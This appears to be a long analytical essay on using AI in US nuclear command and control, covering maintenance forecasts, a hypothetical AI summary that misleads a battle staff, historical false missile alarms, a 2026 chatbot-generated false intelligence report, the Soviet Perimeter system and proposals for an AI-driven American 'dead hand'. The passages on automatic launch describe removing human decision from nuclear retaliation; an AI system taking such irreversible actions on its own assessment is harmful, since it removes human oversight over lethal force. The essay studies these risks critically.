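Using AI for maintenance carries less risk. Units already keep electronic records of repairs and the condition of their equipment, and the Air Force wants AI to predict which parts will fail and when to replace them. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, General Stephen Davis (2026), who heads the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, counts 410 risks from ageing parts that could affect the availability of Minuteman III missiles, although 98% of the missiles are ready for use.

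The missiles' age also makes prediction harder. Cotton compared them to a car from the 1960s, which cannot diagnose its own faults as a modern electric car can. A model would have to rely more on repair records and inspections and less on constant sensor readings. If it missed a worn part, a technician might find it at the next inspection. A false alarm would waste money, and the Air Force might take a working missile off alert. Shanahan also expects AI to be highly valuable, with minimal risk, in warhead design and in weapon safety and security.

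Tracking force status is closer to a decision. Cotton wanted AI to show him the condition of his forces faster. This proposed use would merge reports from missile crews, bomber bases and submarines. If the display showed a bomber as ready while mechanics were still working on it, planners might build an option that the forces could not carry out.

### A hypothetical example: 200 reports on one page

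Suppose an airborne command post takes off during a war between the United States and another nuclear power. It receives 200 reports in an hour. An AI agent, which no one has asked for a recommendation, merges them into a one-page summary for the battle staff, the officers on board who support the commander.

The agent first groups reports that seem to describe the same event, which reduces the 200 reports to 90 events. It then ranks the events by importance and keeps the top 12, because only 12 fit on the page. The other 78 stay in the database, but most of the staff will never open them.

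One of the 12 concerns a radar station in the north. An officer at a nearby base saw a flash and lost contact with the station. His headquarters reworded his report, and an allied liaison officer repeated the headquarters' version. The agent combines these into one line, "Three sources report an explosion at the radar station," although there was only one witness. It puts this line at the top because the station helps to detect missiles.

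A fourth report, from the station's maintenance office that morning, described a fuel leak in a generator. The sender marked it "routine", so the agent ranked it 64th and left it off the page. The summary's statements about the explosion are all true, but omitting the leak makes a possible accident look like an attack. The battle staff tell the president's conference that the enemy has probably begun to destroy American radars. Officers prepare options that focus on responding to that attack, and the president chooses among them. If the page had included the leak, somebody might have phoned the base to ask about a fire.

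The staff could check the agent's work by reading all 200 reports themselves. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person 100 minutes, or five people 20 minutes. They bought the agent because they did not have that time. Even an agent with an independent 98% chance of keeping each vital report would omit at least one about 10% of the time if five of the 200 were vital.

Human staff also select and rank information, and tired people might do it worse than the agent. But several officers reading separate piles tend to make different mistakes, and one of them may remember the generator, while an agent that undervalues routine messages will do so in every summary. Designers could reduce the danger by counting original witnesses instead of reports, linking each line to its sources, and listing the highest-ranked events that did not fit, though each of these would give the staff more to read.

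### The limits of running AI on the aircraft

Scale AI's agreement with BAE Systems includes US "deterrence programs", according to ExecutiveBiz. An airborne command post would be one of the hardest places to run Scale AI's agents.

The first problem is unreliable connections. The Air Force's strategy calls for AI that works on board when connections are slow, intermittent or absent. An agent can keep running without a connection if its model and data are on the aircraft, but the data soon go out of date. A missile base may also stop reporting, either because an enemy has destroyed it or because a radio has failed. Software that kept showing the base's last report as current would hide the loss of contact, so every entry needs to show the time of the report.

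Computing power is another constraint. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 70 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. That fits on one or two of the processors in a modern AI server, but the largest models need at least one whole server. A server with eight Nvidia H100 processors can draw about 10 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The aircraft would have to supply that power and remove that heat in addition to supporting its radios, other computers and crew. Shielding against electromagnetic pulse makes cooling harder because engineers have to screen every vent. The Air Force has published no figure for the power or cooling available to AI on the E-4C, but these limits make smaller models more practical, and smaller models generally make more mistakes on difficult tasks.

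The most useful summary would combine classified material from networks with different levels of secrecy, but an agent that can read all of them could copy a secret into a message for people not cleared to see it. Keeping a separate agent on each network would prevent that, but the staff would have to combine the results themselves. Cotton complained that his command already struggled with incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to run new software on military networks.

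Old equipment would make an AI agent harder to connect. Davis told the Senate that the president's NC3 systems rest on Cold War-era architecture. Many older systems were never meant to exchange data with an AI agent, so engineers would have to write a translator for each one or have a person copy the data by hand. Cotton wanted to minimize manual entry, and a mistyped digit would carry through to everything the agent produced. An agent that could also send commands to those systems would need carefully limited permissions. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that using agents will also require new doctrine and training.

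Finally, the crew could not expect to update a model in flight. The model could process new reports, but its parameters would not change after take-off. Sending a 70-gigabyte replacement over a one-megabit-per-second link would take about six and a half days, and the links that survived a nuclear attack might be far slower. The crew could carry a spare model, but switching to it would not help if both had the same flaw. The Air Force's strategy requires "robust fallback mechanisms". On this aircraft, the obvious fallback is for the battle staff to do the work by hand, which they would have to keep practising.

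The table lists the tasks roughly in order of how directly they affect a launch, from least to most. The times are estimates, and the shortest assume an attack by missiles that take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Task | Stage of AI use in US nuclear command | Closeness to a launch decision | Time to catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecasts | Proposed | Distant; affects how many weapons are ready | Days to months |
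| Cyber defence | In development | Indirect; protects warnings and orders | Hours for a missed intruder; seconds if software cuts a link |
| Force status | Proposed | Indirect; determines which weapons planners count on | Days in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
| Planning before a crisis | Proposed | Indirect; shapes the prepared options | Weeks or months |
| Rerouting of damaged networks | Conjectured | Close if the link carries the president's conference or an order | Seconds to minutes |
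| Sorting and summarising messages | Conjectured | Close; shapes what the staff notice | Minutes |
| Intelligence summaries | Proposed | Close in a crisis; shapes beliefs about the enemy | Weeks in peacetime, under an hour in a crisis |
| Drafting options during a crisis | Proposed | Very close; sets the choices before the president | Minutes |
| Forecasts of an adversary's response | Conjectured | Very close; may favour one option | Possibly none until the adversary acts |
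| Sensor fusion and attack assessment | Proposed | Very close; can start the decision process | About 10 to 15 minutes, if radars provide a separate check |
| Transmission of launch orders | Conjectured; no commander has asked for it | Carries out the decision | About 2 to 9 minutes before land-based missiles leave their silos |

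## What happened when warnings and intelligence reports were wrong?

There is no public record of an AI error inside a nuclear command system. The closest evidence is the false attack warnings from older systems in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and a mistaken intelligence report that an American analyst produced with a chatbot in 2026. The 2026 case occurred outside NC3 and, as far as is publicly known, was unrelated to US nuclear forces. It is relevant because a language model made the mistake and the military began to act on it.

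### Test data on the live displays, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. More than 200 of the missiles appeared to come from submarines. The warning also reached the Pentagon's war room and Strategic Air Command, which at the time ran the US bombers and land-based missiles.

The missiles were part of a NORAD computer test. The test software simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which was a distortion according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

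Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that survives with a White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had found no missiles from submarines. The war room convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. The officers on the call concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

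The alarm still sent ten fighters into the air. The plane serving as the national airborne command post, a role the E-4B fills today, took off without the president or the defence secretary. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

Brown's timings are open to question too. The National Security Archive, in its heading to another set of records, reports that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an "attack was underway". Brown was trying to reassure the president, and his memo included points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions. His figures may be right for the officers who first spotted the error but too short for NORAD as a whole.

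He also told Carter that NORAD had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March. The next day, test data passed as real because a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, while a Pentagon memo of the same date blamed an operator at another site for giving the wrong order.

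The more lasting remedy was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded that this type of false alarm should not recur, because engineers no longer had to test software on the computers used to detect an attack.

### A failed chip, 1980

Brown was less confident seven months after the first alarm. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter of three false warnings in two weeks, all from the same component of NORAD's computer system. The first of these, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, while the display at the Pentagon's alternate war room showed 9,000. The longest warning began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timetable below draws on Brown's memo and a Senate investigation.

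| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The number rises; it soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | Its display begins to show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon war room's display begins to show 200 |
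| Shortly afterwards | The war room's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

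*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the Senate investigation by Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and each post was seeing different data.

The procedures continued after the officers had concluded that there was no threat. The duty officer in the war room convened a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew this. But under standing procedures, a conference at that level signaled Pacific Command to get its airborne command post ready. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

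Doubts may also have reached senior officials later than the missile counts did. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounts that William Odom, a White House military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time and told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of that alarm. Gates's account is second-hand, from Brzezinski. Duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning, but if the account is right, Brzezinski was told of 2,200 missiles before he was told that other sensors had found none.

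Engineers installed a software check to catch any further false warnings. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings reappeared. The new check did not catch them immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers handled this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

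NORAD then switched to a backup computer and made several permanent changes. It gave its line-check messages a different format from real warnings, added software to compare each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and installed a screen that showed its own staff what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

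A contractor's analysis identified the chip as the cause, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. He also warned Carter to expect another false alert someday from an unrelated malfunction.

### A Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

The Soviet case is the most famous of the four but is much less well documented. According to *5 Cold War Close Calls*, an article on the History channel's website, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a bunker where officers monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The rest of the story depends heavily on what Petrov and other Soviet officers recalled years later.

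In the usual version, the system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile exhaust. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to report, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. By his own account he was far from certain, and he didn't know he was right until no missiles arrived.

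Petrov had weaker evidence of a false alarm than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. A ground radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon, so an empty radar screen in the first minutes would not have ruled out a real attack. His main argument was that an American first strike would use many missiles. That was a sensible assumption, but it would have misled him if the United States had opened with a handful of missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

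Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might have waited for radar to confirm it. Soviet engineers reportedly added a cross-check with another satellite afterwards, but there is little public evidence for the details.

### A false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

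Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports CNN's finding that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

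It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or how much of the material it found itself. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the analyst feeding it both the intercepts and the public information, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the intercepts as stored in government databases. A chatbot that searched those databases itself would be closer to the agentic software that Scale AI is developing for the E-4C.

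Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN's sources did not name those officials or explain what had made them look, and it is not known how long the report had been circulating by then.

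The sources described preparations to board the ship. A boarding could have led to shooting between American and Chinese forces, but a war would have required several more decisions. One source nevertheless said the report had "almost started a war", and some of the coverage went further. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* refers to a third world war.

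Every detail comes from CNN's anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that had supplied the intelligence, replied to CNN's questions. When the story appeared, there was no official account of the error and no announced change in procedure.

The conditions that produced the error seem to be common. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and some said its rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to report faster. One source said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. In January 2026 the Pentagon had announced a plan to give AI tools to about three million staff, at every level of classification.

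### What the cases prove

People caught all four errors, and in the American cases they did so by checking the evidence behind the warning. This was fairly easy in 1979 and 1980. The faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so the sensors still gave correct readings, and the two-sensor rule meant officers could consult both satellites and radars. Petrov's job was harder because the sensor itself was wrong.

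Sensors also caused trouble in the United States. In October 1979, a radar tracking a rocket body as it fell out of orbit generated a false launch report. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the range of possible paths for one of them seemed to include the United States. GAO considered the test-data and chip failures preventable but expected false launch reports to recur, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

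The false warnings of June 1980 were also easy to recognise as nonsense because the missile counts changed erratically and no two command posts agreed. A language model's mistakes are harder to spot because its prose is just as fluent when it is wrong. In 2026 the second use of AI made this worse by making a chatbot's guess look like a finished intelligence report. NORAD's line-check messages had a similar flaw, since they looked like real warnings with the numbers left at zero, and NORAD dealt with it by changing the format. Shanahan wants AI use to be disclosed in nuclear planning. Similar disclosure could help with intelligence reports, provided it stayed attached each time somebody rewrote or summarised the text.

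Another of NORAD's remedies was a backup computer that sent the same information to every command post. This ended the contradictory displays, but those contradictions had been one of the officers' reasons for doubting the warning. If the backup had failed, every post might have shown the same false attack, and officers would have had to rely on the sensors and on whether the attack looked plausible.

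The officers' perfect record is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time, so the record cannot show whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts were in some confusion after rejecting the data, and asked whether the posts could have coped if a real attack had followed.

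The record is also too selective to give a reliable rate of dangerous alarms. All the known cases ended without nuclear war, but if one had started a war, there might be no historians left to record it. Many harmless alarms are missing too. NORAD kept no log of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought the equipment produced such data two or three times a year. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. In June 1980 Brown had advised Carter to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

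Routine work is better documented. From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD and the other posts held 3,703 brief conferences about sensor readings or changes to sensors that involved no apparent threat. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about eight a month. Hart and Goldwater counted only four alarms in that period that led to a threat assessment conference. None led to the conference that would have brought in the president. Staff were therefore well practised at rejecting false signals, which probably helped them in June 1980.

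People have caused false alarms as well as caught them. Human mistakes let test data into the live system in November 1979 and again on 6 March 1980. In 2026 the chatbot misidentified the cargo, but the analyst chose to use the chatbot and sent out its conclusion without adequate checks. Of the American cases, only the chip failure was purely mechanical. Replacing a person with software would remove some of these mistakes, such as a switch in the wrong position, but people would still have to write, test and connect the software, and the November 1979 alarm began during that kind of work.

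Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater said the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible if those reactions were bomber crews starting their engines and command aircraft taking off, which fall well short of a nuclear launch.

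Those reactions can still be dangerous if the other side sees them. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that American officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. None of the American nuclear alarms happened under those conditions. The 2026 error occurred in wartime and brought armed personnel closest to using force. The cases are only loosely comparable, because boarding a ship is a far smaller step than launching a missile. But the officials in 2026 had time to re-examine a report before the operation began, whereas the alarm of 3 June 1980 took 33 minutes to wind down, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to reach the United States.

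## What is the case for automating more of the chain?

The most modest argument for automation is that software can give people better information and more time while leaving every decision to them. Even some firm opponents of automated launch accept this argument. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, wrote that AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". To support using AI as an aid, O'Brien points to how much data goes unused. By 2014, the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected.

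He also gives a nuclear example. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade an island that probably held nuclear warheads.

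A program that matched ships across photographs might have found the connection in time. But the connection looks obvious now partly because historians know what the ship was carrying. Such a program would also have flagged many harmless voyages, and the false report of 2026 began when software drew a conclusion about a ship's cargo. The case for automation is strongest for software that shows an analyst both photographs and leaves the conclusion to her.

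Fatigue is another reason to automate. A battle staff ten hours into a flight will overlook reports that it would have noticed in the first hour, and a program will not. However, the same tired people have to check the program's work, so automation helps most with tasks that have a clear right answer, such as detecting that a base has stopped reporting.

Another reason to automate is that an attack could damage communications networks. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) distinguishes the "thick line" of communications that exists before an attack from the "thin line" that would survive one. Software that rerouted traffic might keep the thin line useful for longer, mainly for the calls and reports that people need before they decide. Much of the improvement could also come from replacing old equipment, without AI.

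### Which minutes could software save?

The claim about speed is easier to test, using Blair's timetable for a 30-minute missile attack. Suppose, generously, that software cut the warning teams' assessment from three minutes to one, saved another minute in reaching the president and his advisers, and let the war room send the order in half a minute instead of two. The four and a half minutes saved would raise the president's time to deliberate from seven minutes to eleven and a half.

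Three of those minutes come before the briefing, so the president would begin deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10. The radars would still not detect the missiles until between minutes 10 and 15, because the missiles must first rise above the horizon. He would have only satellite evidence during the extra time, though his staff could use the time to get the defence secretary on the line.

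The remaining minute and a half is saved after his decision, so he could wait until minute 18.5 to decide. If radar confirmation arrived at minute 15, he would have three and a half minutes to consider it instead of two. This saving, which doesn't need AI, is probably the most valuable in the schedule.

Closer or faster weapons could cancel out all the time the software saves. If a submarine's missile would arrive in 15 minutes, the president now has no time to deliberate under either of Blair's two launch schedules. The software would give him about three minutes under the faster schedule and still none under the slower one. Lowther and McGiffin want much more automation than this, but they concede that AI would relieve the pressure only "to a small degree", and that a president with six minutes would still face a fundamental problem.

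The president might not get the minutes that automation saves. Commanders could use them to launch sooner, which would protect more missiles from a first strike but leave him no better informed. The case for decision support is therefore stronger in a crisis that lasts for days than in an attack that lasts half an hour. Preparing new options in minutes instead of hours, as General Cotton wants, also matters mostly before any missile is in the air.

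### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

A bolder argument is that automation could ensure retaliation even if an enemy killed everyone who could order it. An enemy hoping to prevent retaliation by killing those leaders would then have less reason to strike first. The leaders would also have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because their deaths would no longer prevent a response.

The Soviet Union built a system on this reasoning. It was named Perimeter, and became known informally as the Dead Hand. In 1984 Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the Soviet missile forces, received the job of fixing the troubled project, and it went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman tells his story in West Hawaii Today (2012). Accounts based on interviews with Yarynich and other insiders describe roughly these steps:

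1. In a crisis, the Soviet leadership or the General Staff, the highest military command, switches the system on. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, writes that the activating message carries part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors on the ground check for the tremors, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions would cause on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system tests its link to the General Staff. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down. That range comes from Yarynich, as IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* relates.
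4. If the link is dead, the authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which spend about 30 minutes flying over the missile fields and broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles launch without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last part on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo towards Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. US intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

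How automatic Perimeter was depends mainly on step 4. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In Hoffman's account, the officers had a real choice. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a passage from his book in which they "could launch" once they had advance permission and seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and had lost all communications. Hoffman has also said that Soviet designers considered a version with no people in it but rejected it as crazy.

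Former Soviet officials disagreed too. The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed several of them in the early 1990s, and the National Security Archive published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). One general said the system would launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it. An adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee said it worked but was not completely automatic. Two others said the leadership had rejected automatic launch. Some of them may have been describing different designs. By 2007 Blair himself was calling the system semi-automatic, and most later accounts include a human decision.

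Even so, an officer who is allowed to refuse may not feel able to. Thompson (2009), a journalist who interviewed Yarynich at length, describes a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists, who sees every sign that an enemy has just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked what he would do in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Perimeter has two features that later proposals often lack. First, it requires nuclear explosions on the ground, not just a warning. The false attacks of 1979 and 1980 appeared only on screens, so they would not have triggered its seismic sensors. Second, its automation serves partly to restrict launch authority. American predelegation let officers judge whether the conditions for using their authority had been met, while Perimeter's rules were meant to withhold that authority until instruments had detected explosions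 and the link to Moscow had failed.

Perimeter's designers also hoped it would calm Soviet leaders. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves". A leader who received an alarming report could switch it on and wait, knowing that a response would follow even if he died. This is the best version of the survivability argument, but the evidence for it is what designers said the system was for, which doesn't show how a frightened Soviet leader would have behaved. Blair warned that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it would clearly rise in a crisis, which is when leaders would activate the system.

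Keeping the system secret also wasted half of its benefit. The Soviets hid it because they feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. Yarynich told Hoffman that hiding it had been "utter stupidity". Soviet leaders could have drawn confidence from a secret system, but it gave the Americans no extra reason for restraint because they did not know it existed.

Perimeter still seems to exist. Thompson said in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. A former Russian missile commander has since described it as improved and working. Russia has not relied on it alone. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals, and The Moscow Times (2020) reports that President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems even if they were already modern.

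### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin brought the idea to the United States in August 2019, in an article on the defence website War on the Rocks. Lowther then directed research at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time available to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at at least five times the speed of sound, might give only six minutes' warning.

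Lowther and McGiffin considered three other responses. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries to put them under the same pressure and bring them to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin thought that absorbing a strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, possibly including their leaders. They called pre-emption "antithetical to American values", and noted that one uncooperative country could ruin an arms agreement.

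Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had approved in advance for different attacks, and direct the forces. They acknowledged that this goes further than Perimeter, since the software would base the response on its own assessment of the attack. They also admitted that AI's failures are "numerous" and that which option the country chose was not their main concern. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution as giving AI control over the launch button, which is fair to the fourth option but leaves out their doubts.

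In his reply, O'Brien disputed the premise. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard, a warhead that glides to its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are hard to detect, but they had threatened Washington for decades. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon can attack ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Other critics accept the premise. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an *Atlantic* article reprinted by Reader Supported News, agrees that the decision window has shrunk but rejects automation as the remedy.

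In the six-minute case, a missile flying at five times the speed of sound at high altitude, or about 1.5 kilometres a second, would travel roughly 540 kilometres. A ship or submarine off the Atlantic coast could hit Washington from that distance, but every Minuteman silo is farther than that from the sea. In six minutes, such an attack could kill the president but not destroy the silos. The forces would then need a surviving commander more urgently than a way to launch faster.

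Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024). Soon after taking office, the president would study possible attacks with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would speed up the warning process and show him the choice he had made for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of his stored choices and authorise the response itself. He could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so.

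The 2024 version has stronger safeguards. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This could catch an error that only one algorithm made. But if the algorithms disagreed during a six-minute attack, that person would face the time pressure that automation was supposed to remove.

The proposal's best idea is that presidents should prepare. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse nuclear decisions, so they would have to learn how to make them during an attack. A president who had thought through a dozen scenarios in peacetime would probably decide better in seven minutes. He could do that without automation, using a folder of scenarios over a few afternoons, and manual mode would add a quick way to find the relevant one.

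Automatic mode is harder to justify on survivability grounds because it would respond to inbound weapons before any had exploded. Perimeter lets leaders wait out a doubtful warning, but automatic mode would act on it. In effect, it is launch under attack without the president's final decision. Lowther and McGiffin could bring their design closer to Perimeter by requiring detonations and loss of contact with every lawful successor before launch, but the system could not then save silo missiles from a first strike.

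### Other answers to the same problem

Automation is only one way to preserve the ability to retaliate after an attack on the leadership. Blair regarded predelegation as the American counterpart of Perimeter, one that relied less on machinery and more on officers with advance permission to launch. O'Brien listed cheaper alternatives, including mobile command posts, a future Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and "letters of last resort", which are sealed instructions to a submarine captain for use if the government has been destroyed.

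| Answer | Who decides after an attack on the leadership | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | An officer to whom the president gave authority in advance | The officer may misjudge the situation or act without good cause |
| Letters of last resort | The leader, in advance, through the submarine's captain | The captain must work out whether the government still exists |
| Airborne command post | The president or a lawful successor | One of them must survive and stay in contact |
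| Perimeter | Duty officers, in most accounts | Sensors and a dead link may mislead a crew with no other information |
| Automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's system | The president, in advance; software picks the matching response | It can act on a false warning |

All these answers also depend on weapons surviving. Submarines at sea very likely would, so the United States has less need to respond within minutes than the table might suggest. It would need someone with the authority to order a response and a working radio to send the order.

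The E-4C is meant to provide both. Unlike predelegation or a dead hand, it would let a president or successor learn what had happened before deciding, and choose not to retaliate. Its weakness is that this person must first board the aircraft or be connected to it. During the 1979 false alarm, the airborne command post took off without the president or the defence secretary. If the aircraft leaves in time but carries only its battle staff, they can still relay orders but have no authority to issue them. Officials could reduce this risk without automating launch decisions, by keeping potential successors apart during a crisis and practising how to reach them.

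AI itself may make the problem worse. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if advanced AI made assassination by drone easier, the United States might spread launch authority among more people, and other countries might build dead hands. This scenario is speculative, and it is as much a reason to protect successors better as it is to automate.

### Are automated threats more believable?

The boldest argument is that giving up control can be useful. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still swerve. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat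 believable in the same way, because carrying it out would not depend on a person's decision at the last moment.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In one form of this threat, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

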